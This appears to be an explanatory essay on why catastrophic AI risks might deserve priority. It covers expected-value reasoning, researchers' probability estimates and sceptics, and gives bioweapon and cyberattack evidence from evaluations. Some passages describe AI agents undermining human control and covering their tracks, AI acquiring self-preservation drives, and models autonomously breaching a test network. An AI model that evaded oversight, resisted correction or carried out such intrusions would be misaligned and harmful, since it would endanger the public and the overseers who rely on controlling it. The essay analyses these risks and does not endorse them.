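# Arguments for Prioritising Low-Probability Catastrophic Risks from Advanced AI

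## What does the argument claim?

In debates about catastrophe, advanced AI means general-purpose systems at least as capable as today's best models, which can write software, do research and carry out long tasks with little supervision. The term includes the stronger successors that companies are building. Many researchers who work on such systems think these systems could one day cause a disaster on the scale of a world war or worse. They disagree widely about how likely this is, but many think preventing it deserves priority even if it will probably never happen, much as a city may pay for defences against a flood that most of its residents will never see.

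The argument is that advanced AI could do damage so large, or so lasting, that societies could not recover from it. Nobody knows how likely that is, and the chance may well be small, but it is not small enough to ignore. People can reduce it if they act before the most dangerous systems exist, for example by testing models or working out how to keep them under control. Since so much would be lost, even a slight reduction in the chance is worth a great deal of money and attention, and the same resources would achieve less against AI's other harms. Governments, companies and researchers should therefore make this danger one of their top priorities.

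The core claim is that people should take even a small probability of catastrophe seriously because the impact could be so large, as Yoshua Bengio, one of the pioneers of modern AI, argues in *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, the philosopher Hilary Greaves (2023) makes a stronger but more hedged claim. She argues that the stakes are so high that even a tiny cut in the probability "could plausibly score very highly", in which case reducing the risk is plausibly among humanity's top priorities.

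The argument has five premises:

1. Advanced AI could cause harm that is vast or irreversible.
2. The chance of such harm is not negligible.
3. Effort made now can lower that chance.
4. A small chance of such harm can justify a large effort.
5. The effort does more good here than it would against other harms from AI.

Any one of these premises could be false while the other four are true. Someone may expect serious AI accidents and still reject premise 1 because they think societies recover from accidents. Premise 2 fails if a route to disaster is possible in theory but depends on too many safeguards failing in a row. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) develop this point in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, arguing that the first failure, its spread, the collapse of each barrier and the loss of any way to recover all need their own evidence, and that proving one step does not prove the whole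 path.

Premise 3 can fail even for a grave and likely danger. A nearby supernova could devastate life on Earth, and nobody spends money on preventing one, because nobody could. With AI the doubt is more about knowledge. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), a report from an international body based in Beijing, describes the conditions that could trigger a catastrophe as insufficiently understood, and it is hard to block a path that nobody can trace. (The report's own conclusion is that developers should test for dangerous capabilities before they release a system, which is a bet that premise 3 is true.)

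Premise 4 is about how to make decisions, so a person can accept every fact about AI and still refuse to base large budgets on small probabilities. Premise 5 compares preventing catastrophe with other priorities, including harms that are already happening. According to the same report, AI has already contributed to tangible harm through crime, false information and failures in critical systems. A reader who accepts the first four premises but rejects premise 5 has a reason to spend something on preventing catastrophe, but not to put it first.

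The argument for priority requires all five premises to be true. Someone who is 80% confident in each premise, and who treats them as independent, should be only about 33% confident that all five are true. The premises are not quite independent, because the worse the harm in premise 1, the smaller the chance in premise 2 can be and still matter.

The importance of each premise also depends on the size of the risk. Several prominent researchers now put the chance of catastrophe above 10%. At that level, the argument barely needs premise 4, because people insure their houses against far smaller risks without any special theory to justify it. Nearly all the dispute is then about whether the 10% estimate is right. If the chance is one in 10,000 or less, the argument relies heavily on premise 4.

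### Risk and expected value

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence by more than 100 independent experts, uses the technical definition of risk, "the combination of the probability and severity of a harm" (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026). In ordinary speech, "risk" often means just probability. Under the technical definition, an unlikely event can be a greater risk than a likely one if its harm is severe enough, so calling a risk "small" because the event is improbable ignores severity.

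Expected value is the usual way to combine how likely an outcome is with how much is at stake. It is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. Suppose a town can afford either a new ambulance, which will certainly save 10 lives, or repairs to a dam. A dam collapse would kill 5,000 people, and the repairs would cut the chance of one from 2% to 1%. The ambulance has an expected value of 10 lives. The repairs reduce expected deaths from 100 to 50, so their expected value is 50 lives, five times as much, even though there is a 99% chance that they make no difference.

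This calculation depends on the fall of one percentage point, not on the 2% that the town started from. If the engineers could reduce the chance only to 1.9%, the repairs would save 5 lives in expectation and the ambulance would be the better buy. Likewise, a high probability of catastrophe from AI is not enough to justify a particular project, and a project can still be worthwhile when the probability is low if it reduces that probability enough.

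"Low probability" itself covers a very wide range in this debate. Three figures that people might all describe as low lie a thousandfold apart:

| Chance | Everyday comparison (United States) | Expected deaths if the event killed all 8 billion people alive |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | Dying on the roads in a given year | 800,000 |
| 1% | Dying in a motor-vehicle crash at some point in life | 80 million |
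| 10% | Somewhat less than the lifetime chance of dying of cancer | 800 million |

A risk of one in 10,000 is close to an American's risk of dying in a traffic crash in a given year. The US road-safety agency NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025* estimates 36,640 deaths, or roughly one for every 9,300 Americans. The National Safety Council, an American non-profit, puts the lifetime odds of dying at 1 in 101 for motor-vehicle crashes and 1 in 7 for cancer.

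A probability of AI catastrophe is incomplete unless it comes with a time period. In the road figures, one in 10,000 a year and 1% over a lifetime describe much the same danger, because an annual risk of one in 10,000 adds up to about 1% if it holds steady for a century. Two people who seem to disagree by a factor of a hundred about AI risk may therefore only be thinking of different periods.

### Catastrophic, irreversible, existential

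A catastrophic risk is a chance of harm on a very large scale, but definitions of that scale vary. Some laws measure it in deaths or dollars. Bengio includes severe damage to human rights and democracy as well as the death of a large fraction of humanity. The World Internet Conference puts catastrophic and existential risks in a single category, defined by widespread consequences that are difficult to reverse. Two forecasters who both give "catastrophe" a 5% chance may therefore have quite different events in mind, and their estimates are hard to interpret unless they state their thresholds.

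Irreversible harm is harm that nobody can undo on any timescale that matters to the people it affects. The size of a harm is often a poor guide to its permanence. The Second World War killed tens of millions of people, and no one could bring them back, yet most of the countries it wrecked had working cities and institutions again within a generation. The death of a language is a much smaller harm, but it is permanent. Permanence matters to the argument because a lasting loss falls on everyone who comes later as well as on those alive at the time. It also prevents people from making a technology safe in the usual way, by learning from accidents.

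An existential catastrophe is either human extinction or a permanent loss of most of humanity's future prospects. Greaves rejects defining the term by extinction alone, because that would leave out outcomes that humans survive but that would be about as bad. In one of her examples, a nuclear war or a pandemic reduces humanity to a small population living at subsistence level, and advanced civilisation never returns. In another, technology lets an oppressive regime take permanent control of the whole world, and most people who live after that have bad lives.

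Greaves's solution is to define an existential catastrophe as an event that destroys a large fraction of the expected value that immediate extinction would destroy. She suggests 50% or 90% as reasonable thresholds. To use invented numbers, suppose the future as it now stands is worth 100, extinction is worth 0, and a future under a permanent world dictatorship is worth 5. Suppose also that there is a 1% chance that people overthrow the regime and get the full 100 back, a case Greaves calls "Dictatorship with narrow escape hatch". The expected value after the takeover is 0.01 × 100 + 0.99 × 5, or about 6. The takeover has destroyed about 94% of what extinction would destroy, so it counts as an existential catastrophe even though a way out still exists. "Permanent" here has to mean "very likely to last", since nobody living through such an event could be certain that it would.

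Including these outcomes also makes premise 1 less dependent on one contested view in ethics. Philosophers disagree about whether extinction would be enormously bad. Those who think that the goodness of the world is the total welfare of everyone who ever lives tend to think it would be. The implications are less clear for those who think an outcome is worse only if it is worse for someone, or for those who give far more weight to suffering than to happiness. As Greaves points out, even people who doubt that extinction would be so terrible are likely to regard a permanent tyranny as a catastrophe.

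Sienicki and Sienicki similarly treat extinction, irreversible collapse and permanent disempowerment as separate outcomes. Disempowerment differs from the other two because it requires no disaster. People could hand over one decision after another until they had no realistic way to take them back, and they might be materially comfortable throughout. The distinction also weakens careless versions of the argument, because evidence that AI could cause severe disruption is weaker than evidence that it could cause any of these three outcomes, and it does not show that recovery would fail.

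### Three families of danger

The dangers in this debate fall into three families, according to where the harm comes from.

Misuse is harm that people cause on purpose with the help of AI, for instance by building a weapon or attacking a power grid.

Structural risk is harm that arises from how AI changes competition, institutions or the balance of power, with no single culprit or malfunction. The term comes from Zwetsloot and Dafoe's *Thinking About Risks From AI* (2019). They thought the usual split between misuse and accidents was incomplete, and gave the example of the European railway system before the First World War. On one prominent (and still debated) reading, interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all, which helped turn a crisis into a general war. The trains ran as intended and nobody misused them. Zwetsloot and Dafoe also offer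 a rough test for telling structural risk from misuse. Changing one malicious person's behaviour could greatly reduce the danger from misuse, but replacing any one person would leave a structural risk about the same.

Loss of control means AI systems acting against human wishes in ways people can no longer correct or stop. The term is narrower than "accident", which also covers malfunctions in systems that remain under human control, such as a self-driving car hitting a wall.

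Other writers classify the risks in much the same way. *International AI Safety Report 2026* separates malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) separates misuse, misalignment (systems that pursue the wrong goals) and systemic risks, and treats severity as a separate dimension, so that each kind of cause can produce small or enormous harms. These categories can overlap, because what looks like a technical accident may have a structural cause. Zwetsloot and Dafoe report that the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in 2018 had detected the victim in time, but that engineers under pressure to impress their new chief executive had switched off the emergency brake.

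Much of the argument does not depend on loss of control, although public debate tends to concentrate on it and sceptics often treat the whole case as resting on it. Bengio proposes a formula for polling experts that illustrates this. It multiplies three probabilities: that people will soon know how to build a cheap superhuman AI (*A*); that someone then either orders it to do something catastrophic (*B*) or sets it up so that it becomes autonomous and dangerously misaligned (*C*); and that existing defences fail (1 − *D*). The risk is therefore *A* × [1 − (1 − *B*)(1 − *C*)] × (1 − *D*). A reader who thinks that machines will never slip out of control can set *C* to zero, which leaves *A* × *B* × (1 − *D*). If *A*, *B* and *C* are each 50% and the defences work nine times in ten, the full formula gives 3.75% and the version without misaligned machines gives 2.5%, so two-thirds of the risk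 in this example comes from AI that does what it is told. These inputs are made up, and a lower value for *B* would shrink the risk that remains when *C* is zero.

The formula treats *B* and *C* as independent, which may favour the sceptic too much. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) raises the possibility that they are inversely related, so that learning that a machine takeover is unrealistic could make catastrophic misuse more likely. This is plausible because an AI that reliably follows orders is a better tool for anyone who wants to do harm with it.

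Some people who dismiss the idea of rogue machines already reason this way. *Why They Disagree* (2025), an analysis of public arguments about AI risk, found eight speakers on the optimistic side who regard AI systems as tools with no will of their own and conclude that any danger to civilisation comes from human misuse. They disagree about the source of the danger, but their view is consistent with premise 1. Structural risks, such as competitive races and the concentration of power, do not require a disobedient machine either. Both are among the risks that 272 experts were asked to rate for catastrophic harm in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The permanent dictatorship in Greaves's list also requires no disobedient machine, since the regime stays in power because its technology works.

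## How have senior AI researchers made the case?

Among senior researchers, Bengio has set out the argument in the most detail. As he wrote in 2024 in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, no one currently knows how to make an AI that matches or surpasses human experts behave as its developers intend. No one knows when such a system will arrive either. In 2023 Bengio was 95% confident that it was 5 to 20 years away. Before ChatGPT he had estimated 20 to 100 years, and had agreed with the people who now tell him the problem can wait. Laws, regulators and treaties take years or decades to set up, so a society that waits for certainty may start too late.

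Bengio argues that if governments slow AI down unnecessarily, people will get a cure for cancer somewhat later, but if the optimists are wrong, everyone may die or lose their freedom. He therefore puts the burden of proof on those who see nothing to worry about, and wants very strong evidence from them. In 2023 he called this attitude "agnostic prudence", and a year later he tied it to the precautionary principle. It doesn't require an estimate of the probability of extinction. He thinks experts can disagree about the odds and still agree that the risk needs special attention, if only to make sure that the odds are tiny.

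In a 2025 interview with the *Wall Street Journal*, Bengio said that extinction, and lesser catastrophes such as the destruction of democracies, are "so bad that even if there was only a 1% chance" of them, it would not be acceptable (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *AI godfather warns humanity risks extinction by hyperintelligent machines*, 2025).

Bengio's 1% is a limit on acceptable risk, not an estimate of the actual risk, and it is incomplete. He gave no period for it, though he expected major risks to appear within five to ten years. He also didn't say what people would have to give up to remove the risk, and it is hard to call a risk unacceptable without some idea of that. He applied the same 1% to two very different losses, one of which was the end of democracy. Democracies have collapsed and come back, as Germany's did after 1945, so the end of democracy is an existential catastrophe in Greaves's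 sense only if it is very likely to last.

### Four propositions

Bengio's formula for polling experts replaces one vague question about doom with four narrower ones. In full, the propositions are:

- *A*: within 10 years, people will know how to build a superhuman AI at a cost that a midsize company can afford.
- *B*: if *A* is true, someone on Earth will deliberately tell such an AI to do something that would be catastrophic if it succeeded.
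- *C*: if *A* is true, someone will instruct such an AI in a way that makes it autonomous and dangerously misaligned, for instance by giving it a strong goal of self-preservation.
- *D*: even if *A* happens, and then *B* or *C*, existing defences will protect people from catastrophe.

"Superhuman" here means better than people at a vast array of tasks, not at every task. All four propositions assume that regulation and the structure of society stay as they are, so the result is a forecast of what happens if people do nothing about the danger.

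Suppose, with invented values, that *A* is 50%, *B* and *C* are 20% each, and *D* is 80%. The chance that *B* or *C* happens is 1 − 0.8 × 0.8, or 36%, and the chance that the defences fail is 20%, so the total is 0.5 × 0.36 × 0.2, or 3.6%. If *C* is zero, the total is still 2%, twice Bengio's ceiling.

Treating *B* and *C* as independent has little effect on the total, which would be 4% if the two never happened together and 2% if they always did. A pollster can make a more serious error when combining answers from several experts. Bengio advises averaging the product over the whole spread of answers. A pollster who instead averages the answers to each question separately and then multiplies the averages is treating *A* and *D* as unrelated, although the fast progress that makes *A* likely also leaves less time to build defences.

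Two experts might both put *B* and *C* at 20% but disagree about *A* and *D*. The first expects fast progress and weak defences, and puts *A* at 90% and *D* at 60%. The second puts *A* at 10% and *D* at 100%. Their average answers are the values used above, which give a total of 3.6%. But the first expert's total is about 13% and the second's is zero, so the average of their totals is about 6.5%, almost double.

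*B* and *C* also depend on how many people can use the system, since both are about what "someone on Earth" will do. Bengio estimates that restricting access by a factor of 1,000 would cut the overall probability by almost as much. In the example, it would fall from 3.6% to about one in 22,000 if every user were equally likely to cause harm and acted independently. That assumption is doubtful, because a hostile government may be both more dangerous than the average user and harder to keep out.

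In 2023 Bengio had little direct evidence for *B*. One of his examples was Chaos-GPT, an AI agent that someone had jokingly told to destroy humanity but that was far too weak to do it. By December 2025 he had more evidence from tests and incidents. In Time's *We're Not Ready for AI's Risks*, he cited several developers' reports that their models had crossed new thresholds for biological risk, and a major cyberattack that Anthropic had intercepted. This evidence supports the claim that AI could help someone cause great harm more than the claim that anyone will use it to cause a catastrophe, and it has little bearing on *C*.

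### Statements and percentages, 2023 to 2025

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that called for the world to make preventing human extinction by AI "a global priority", as it should with dangers like pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of AI researchers signed it, as did the chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic. The mathematician Sergiu Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, finds the executives' support paradoxical because their companies were among the most aggressive in pursuing the technology. The statement includes no probability, so someone who put the chance of extinction at one in 1,000 could sign it alongside someone who put it at one in two.

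A year later 25 authors, including Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, published "Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress" in *Science*. They went further than the 2023 statement by proposing remedies, including that companies and public funders spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety. They didn't base their case on a numerical probability of catastrophe either.

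The percentages came mostly from interviews. Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work that underlies modern AI, gave the best-known one in December 2024, when he put the chance that AI causes human extinction within 30 years at 10% to 20%. He had earlier said 10%, so newspapers such as the Irish Examiner, in *'Godfather of AI' shortens odds of the technology wiping out humanity*, reported that he thought the danger had grown. But when the BBC asked him whether his view had changed, he began with "Not really", according to NDTV's *'Godfather Of AI' Warns Tech Could Wipe Out Humanity*. The wide range may simply express his uncertainty. A year earlier, his main message had been that there was "enormous uncertainty" about what would happen next, according to the University of Toronto's *Humanity is at a 'turning point' with AI*. In a CBS interview that Fortune covered, he also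 warned of AI taking control of people, which is a different outcome from extinction.

Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of a standard AI textbook, objects in *Human Compatible* (2019) to the usual way of building AI, in which engineers give a machine a fixed objective. If they leave out something people care about, a more capable machine will do more damage pursuing the objective. Russell compares this with fossil-fuel companies that pursue profit at the expense of the climate, an example that Bengio borrows to show how hard it is to write rules without loopholes. On this view, greater intelligence alone would not make a machine safe. The argument doesn't rely on a probability of disaster, and it can't be used to estimate how likely a disaster is or when one might happen.

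In July 2025 the podcaster Lex Fridman asked Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, for the probability that human civilisation destroys itself. Hassabis declined to give a number because it would imply a precision that isn't there, but he said the chance was "definitely non-zero" and "probably non-negligible", according to the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Demis Hassabis*. He wanted perhaps ten times as much research on the risks. Bengio responds to the same uncertainty with precaution, but Hassabis responds with "cautious optimism" because he sees huge stakes on both sides. He said he would be really worried about how humanity could cope with problems such as climate change and disease if something like AI were not on the way.

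This is a serious challenge to Bengio's comparison of mistakes, which works best if delay does little harm. Bengio can reply that a late cure still arrives, whereas extinction is permanent. That is persuasive for a delay of a few years and a risk of several per cent, but much less so for a delay of decades and a risk of one in 10,000, since tens of millions of people die of disease every year. Hassabis has since put more emphasis on restraint. At a Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026) event in June 2026, he worried about a "race to the bottom" among AI companies and called for "smart regulation".

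Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave a higher probability for a vaguer outcome. When an interviewer at a September 2025 conference asked for his "p(doom)", slang for the probability that AI destroys humanity, he said he hated the term but put the chance that things go "really, really badly" at 25%, as Axios reported in *Amodei on AI* (2025). He may have been including outcomes well short of extinction, and he seems to have set no date. In a 38-page essay four months later, he warned of civilisation-level damage unless people intervened quickly and wisely, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026).

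### What changed in 2026

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies (those that build the most capable models) signed a statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, as well as Dawn Song and Anca Dragan, who had co-written the *Science* paper and by then held senior posts at Meta and Google. The signatories were concerned that AI may soon do AI research by itself. They saw "a real risk" that progress would then outrun people's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. They wrote that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone, so they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing down together.

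The signatories asked for a way to slow AI development, but did not ask anyone to slow it yet, and they gave no probability of catastrophe. They also signed for different reasons. Leo Gao of OpenAI commented that humanity must coordinate to slow the race if it is to survive. Laura Weidinger of Google wrote only that if AI is going to be as transformational as electricity, people should be intentional about how they introduce it. A signature is therefore weak evidence that someone expects a catastrophe.

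On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". He thought their safety work was too weak for the pressure it operates under, though he didn't accuse them of faking it, as Stanciuc (2026) points out in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. Researchers can see the hazards but carry on because they believe a competitor would move faster if they stopped. He also thought private companies should not be making such a decision alone. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), he had in mind systems that would soon be able to "hack anything" and acquire real power and resources.

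Coxon wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals that people intend), publicly agreed and put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10%. He added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) and was "not clearly on track" to have one. According to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), Samuel Marks, another research lead at Anthropic, wrote that more senior employees are generally more concerned. The radio station Gaydio reported that Hubinger called the risk from the models on sale at the time low, but was worried about an AI that uses its abilities to build a smarter version of itself.

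The same week, when Paul Christiano joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI, he estimated the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three years. Christiano used to lead alignment research at OpenAI and had long expected AI to advance gradually and fairly safely, as Chivers (2026) notes in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*.

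Christiano (2026) argues in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board* that AI may soon be able to do all of AI research, perhaps in several months and perhaps in several years. Better AI would then produce better AI researchers, and six months of this could bring more progress in algorithms than the nearly ten years since the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. He also warns that companies train AI agents to maximise reward, which could teach an agent to undermine human control and cover its tracks. Christiano thinks recent incidents show that this possibility is not just theoretical. If people build superintelligence without better alignment, he expects them to lose control of it permanently, and then "most people could die".

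Later that month Neel Nanda, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, put the chance that AI leads to human extinction at 10% or more and called this "ridiculously high". He spoke in one of a series of videos that the non-profit Palisade Research collected from current and former AI company staff, according to a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*.

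| | Figure | Outcome | Period | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hinton, December 2024 | 10–20% | Human extinction | 30 years | 0.4–0.7% |
| Amodei, September 2025 | 25% | Things go "really, really badly" | Not stated | – |
| Hubinger, September 2026 | Above 10% | AI kills all humans | 10 years | Above 1% |
| Christiano, September 2026 | 4% | Catastrophic, irreversible loss of control | 1 year | 4% |
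| Christiano, September 2026 | 15% | Catastrophic, irreversible loss of control | 3 years | About 5% |
| Nanda, September 2026 | At least 10% | Human extinction | Not stated | – |

The last column spreads each figure evenly over its period to make the figures easier to compare, though none of these researchers proposed doing so. Hinton and Hubinger give similar figures, but Hubinger's period is a third as long. Christiano's yearly rate is several times Hubinger's, but it is for an outcome that many people might survive. His two figures also imply that he expects the danger to grow, from 4% in the first year to about 6% in each of the next two.

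Bengio chose 1% in 2025 because it sounds small, to argue that even so small a chance would be too much. Hubinger, Christiano and Nanda were giving their own estimates, which they don't consider small. The argument had moved from "small but unacceptable" to "not small", so it hardly depends on premise 4. Bengio's older argument never depended on the new estimates, so it would remain even if they proved wrong.

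It is less clear how much people's beliefs changed, as opposed to what they were willing to say. Hinton had said 10% before the end of 2024, and according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, influential figures had echoed Hubinger's position for years. Coxon claimed that executives and senior researchers admit to more fear in private than to the press. Christiano is the clearest case of someone who had changed his mind. The people who speak up are probably also more worried than their colleagues, so surveys measure the whole field's views better than the statements of a handful of public figures do.

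### The sceptics

In September, a common response to the warnings was that they were marketing. Critics told Axios that Anthropic and OpenAI exaggerate the power of their products to raise their valuations and attract regulation that would favour them over smaller rivals. Anthropic was weeks away from selling shares to the public at a valuation that could reach $2 trillion. Coxon left two months before he would have received his equity, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), so the charge doesn't fit him well. It is harder to dismiss for people who still work at the companies. But sincere forecasts can still be wrong. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, the computer scientist Cal Newport remembers hearing in 2023 about a former OpenAI engineer who was certain that runaway self-improvement was months away.

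A related complaint is that people mistake these numbers for expertise. In *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, the engineer Jake Gold (2026) writes that most people who hear "10%" from the head of alignment science at Anthropic will take it for an expert estimate. Yet nobody has observed an extinction caused by AI, and no field has a track record of predicting one. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor have long made a similar objection to using such numbers in policy. Christiano partly concedes the point, since he presents his figures as statements of subjective belief and not as the output of a model. Gold's objection is strong against the 10%, but it also rules out confidence that the true figure is close to zero.

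Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Bengio and Hinton, disagrees with them about how AI will develop and behave. He accepts that AI will one day be smarter than people, but he has long argued that language models will not get there because they have no proper model of the physical world and cannot plan as people and animals do. He also denies that intelligence brings a wish to dominate. In his view, people have that wish because they evolved as social animals, and engineers can build machines without it. In late 2025 he left Meta to found a company that works on an alternative to language models.

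LeCun's point about language models is a reason to lower *A* in Bengio's formula, or at least to expect it later. Events in 2026 have weakened this point. On the day Coxon resigned, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics, which as many as 10,000 AI agents had worked on together. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that such systems can't plan, though it is little evidence of how they would cope with the physical world. LeCun's point about domination lowers *C*. Bengio replies that an AI could acquire a drive for self-preservation as a side effect of some innocent goal, or because a few people who would welcome AI overlords deliberately gave it one. Neither of LeCun's points directly affects *B*.

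Klainerman disputes the idea behind most of the September warnings, that AI will soon improve itself without limit. Existing systems improve parts of themselves within frameworks that people designed. AlphaZero learned chess and Go by playing against itself, and AlphaEvolve has improved algorithms used to train its own underlying model. Klainerman considers this radically different from a self-sustaining process. He compares the pursuit of such a process to the attempt to make life from ordinary chemicals. After 70 years, chemists can produce many of the components but cannot get them to sustain one another. He also doubts that optimisation can produce new concepts, and asks what a machine would have to optimise to discover calculus or evolution. AI's success with famous mathematical problems does not persuade him, because he thinks the creative core of mathematics lies in new ideas rather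 than proofs.

If Klainerman is right, Christiano's three-year figure is much too high, since it relies on AI taking over AI research. But the comparison with chemistry is weaker than it looks, because chemists are trying to start a process from nothing, whereas AI research is already under way, with people involved, and companies are automating more and more of it. It could speed up a great deal while people still supply some of the ideas. Klainerman's argument also mostly doesn't apply to misuse, because an AI would not need to discover anything as deep as calculus to help someone make a weapon.

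Bengio and Klainerman also disagree about who has the burden of proof. Klainerman thinks that those who predict an intelligence explosion must explain how it would work, and he calls confident predictions that AI will soon kill everyone irresponsible. This is the normal standard in science, where a surprising claim needs evidence before anyone accepts it. Bengio applies the standard of a safety inspector, who wants evidence that a bridge will hold before letting traffic onto it. A person can consistently hold both views and conclude that nobody has shown either that AI will cause a catastrophe or that it is safe to build.

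## How could AI cause irreversible harm without escaping human control?

The warnings of September 2026 were mostly about machines that people could no longer control. Even if that seems far-fetched, machines that obey people could still lead to irreversible harm in five ways: biological weapons, cyberattacks on infrastructure, a seizure of power by a small group, war, and a slow erosion of human influence.

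### Biological weapons

Someone who wants to cause an epidemic needs skills that take years to learn. In the 1990s the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money, laboratories and trained scientists, but its attempts to spread anthrax still failed to kill anyone. A chatbot that gives patient, expert guidance could help a small group overcome such failures. The attackers would then need few resources because infected people would spread the disease for them, whereas the damage from a bomb is limited by what its makers can pay for.

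In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute, an American non-profit that studies prediction, asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity how likely people were to cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. It also asked how their answers would change if AI reached certain abilities. The median answers come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*:

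| Assumption | Chance of such an epidemic in the year |
|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, but with safeguards | 0.4% |

Under the safeguards, AI companies would have to keep their most capable models private and block attempts to trick the models into giving dangerous help, and sellers of synthetic DNA would have to check their customers and orders. The experts thought these measures would remove about nine-tenths of the risk AI had added. Their estimate is good support for premise 3, that effort now can lower the danger.

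Most of the experts did not expect AI to match the virologists until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had already done so by April 2025. Taken literally, their answers therefore implied a risk of 1.5% a year, or about a 14% chance of at least one such epidemic in a decade, compared with 3% at the baseline rate. But the virology test uses written questions, and an AI that answers them well may still be unable to guide a beginner through the practical work.

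*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI helps novices with laboratory work. For eight weeks, 153 people with little laboratory experience attempted tasks that resemble the production of a virus. Half could use only the internet, and the other half could also use leading AI models. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Pooling all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.75 to 2.6 times. AI helped beginners much more with work done entirely on a computer, raising their accuracy from about 5% to more than 17% in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026).

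The trial surprised most of the 77 forecasters and experts who had tried to predict its result. Their median guess was that 27% of the people with AI would succeed. After they learned the outcome, their median estimate of the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 fell from 0.3% to 0.2%, according to Parry, Williams and colleagues in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. (Unlike the 2025 question, this one explicitly counted laboratory accidents and outbreaks that did $1 trillion of damage.) They said they would raise the estimate to 0.7% if a later trial found that AI made success five times as likely.

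A later trial may well find a bigger effect. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reviewed the participants' conversations and notebooks and found that only 29 people with AI had a workable plan for one of the tasks, not 56 as the original analysis suggested. Twelve of them completed it, so the success rate among people with a sound plan was 41% rather than 21%. The lower figure had made a lack of manual skill look like the main obstacle, but the AI models had often given wrong advice, and 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes. The drop to 0.2% is therefore probably too reassuring about current models.

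Trained scientists may be a greater worry than beginners because they need less help. In September 2026 Anthropic described five cases in which scientists had used its Claude models for research that could have supported biological weapons, as Gounder (2026) reports in *Anthropic report*. Such research can also have peaceful uses, so the cases are weak evidence that anyone meant harm.

An epidemic that kills 100,000 people is a disaster, but it falls far short of an existential catastrophe. Covid-19 killed many millions, and no country collapsed. The deaths are permanent, and the disease might be too, since smallpox is the only human disease that people have eradicated. To destroy most of humanity's prospects, an epidemic would have to kill so many people that the survivors could never rebuild, despite vaccines, quarantines and the isolation of some populations. The forecasts and the trial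 offer little evidence about an event of that size.

### Cyberattacks on infrastructure

Hostile states and criminals already attack power grids and hospitals through their computers. In December 2015, hackers cut electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine, and engineers restored it within hours by operating the equipment by hand. An AI that can break into networks by itself would let more groups attempt such attacks, including many at once. The damage would spread because water pumps, phones and payment systems depend on electricity.

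The clearest evidence about what AI can do here comes from the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests AI models. Its hardest test, Zero Energy, simulates the office network of a fictional company that does sensitive research. AISI had deliberately left a weak route for models to find in earlier tests, but it left none in this one. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models broke in without human help on every run they completed. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released only in July, failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, with a median cost of $168 and a median time of 15.4 hours, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

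AISI switched off the safeguards that normally limit the models' help with hacking, so a member of the public could not simply repeat the attack. A setup error also gave the models more initial access than AISI had intended, much like an intruder already inside the network. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that the network had automated defences but no security team watching it.

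The lack of a security team in the test matters a great deal. In a well-run company, people investigate alarms, disconnect infected machines and cancel stolen passwords, and 15 hours gives them time to do it. The test did not measure whether the models could avoid detection, stay inside a network or do lasting damage. But plenty of organisations, such as small water companies, have nobody on watch at night, and for them the test is more realistic. Low cost also helps attackers. Even if active defenders stopped 99% of attacks, an attacker could try 100 companies at $168 each, for a total of $16,800, and expect to get into one.

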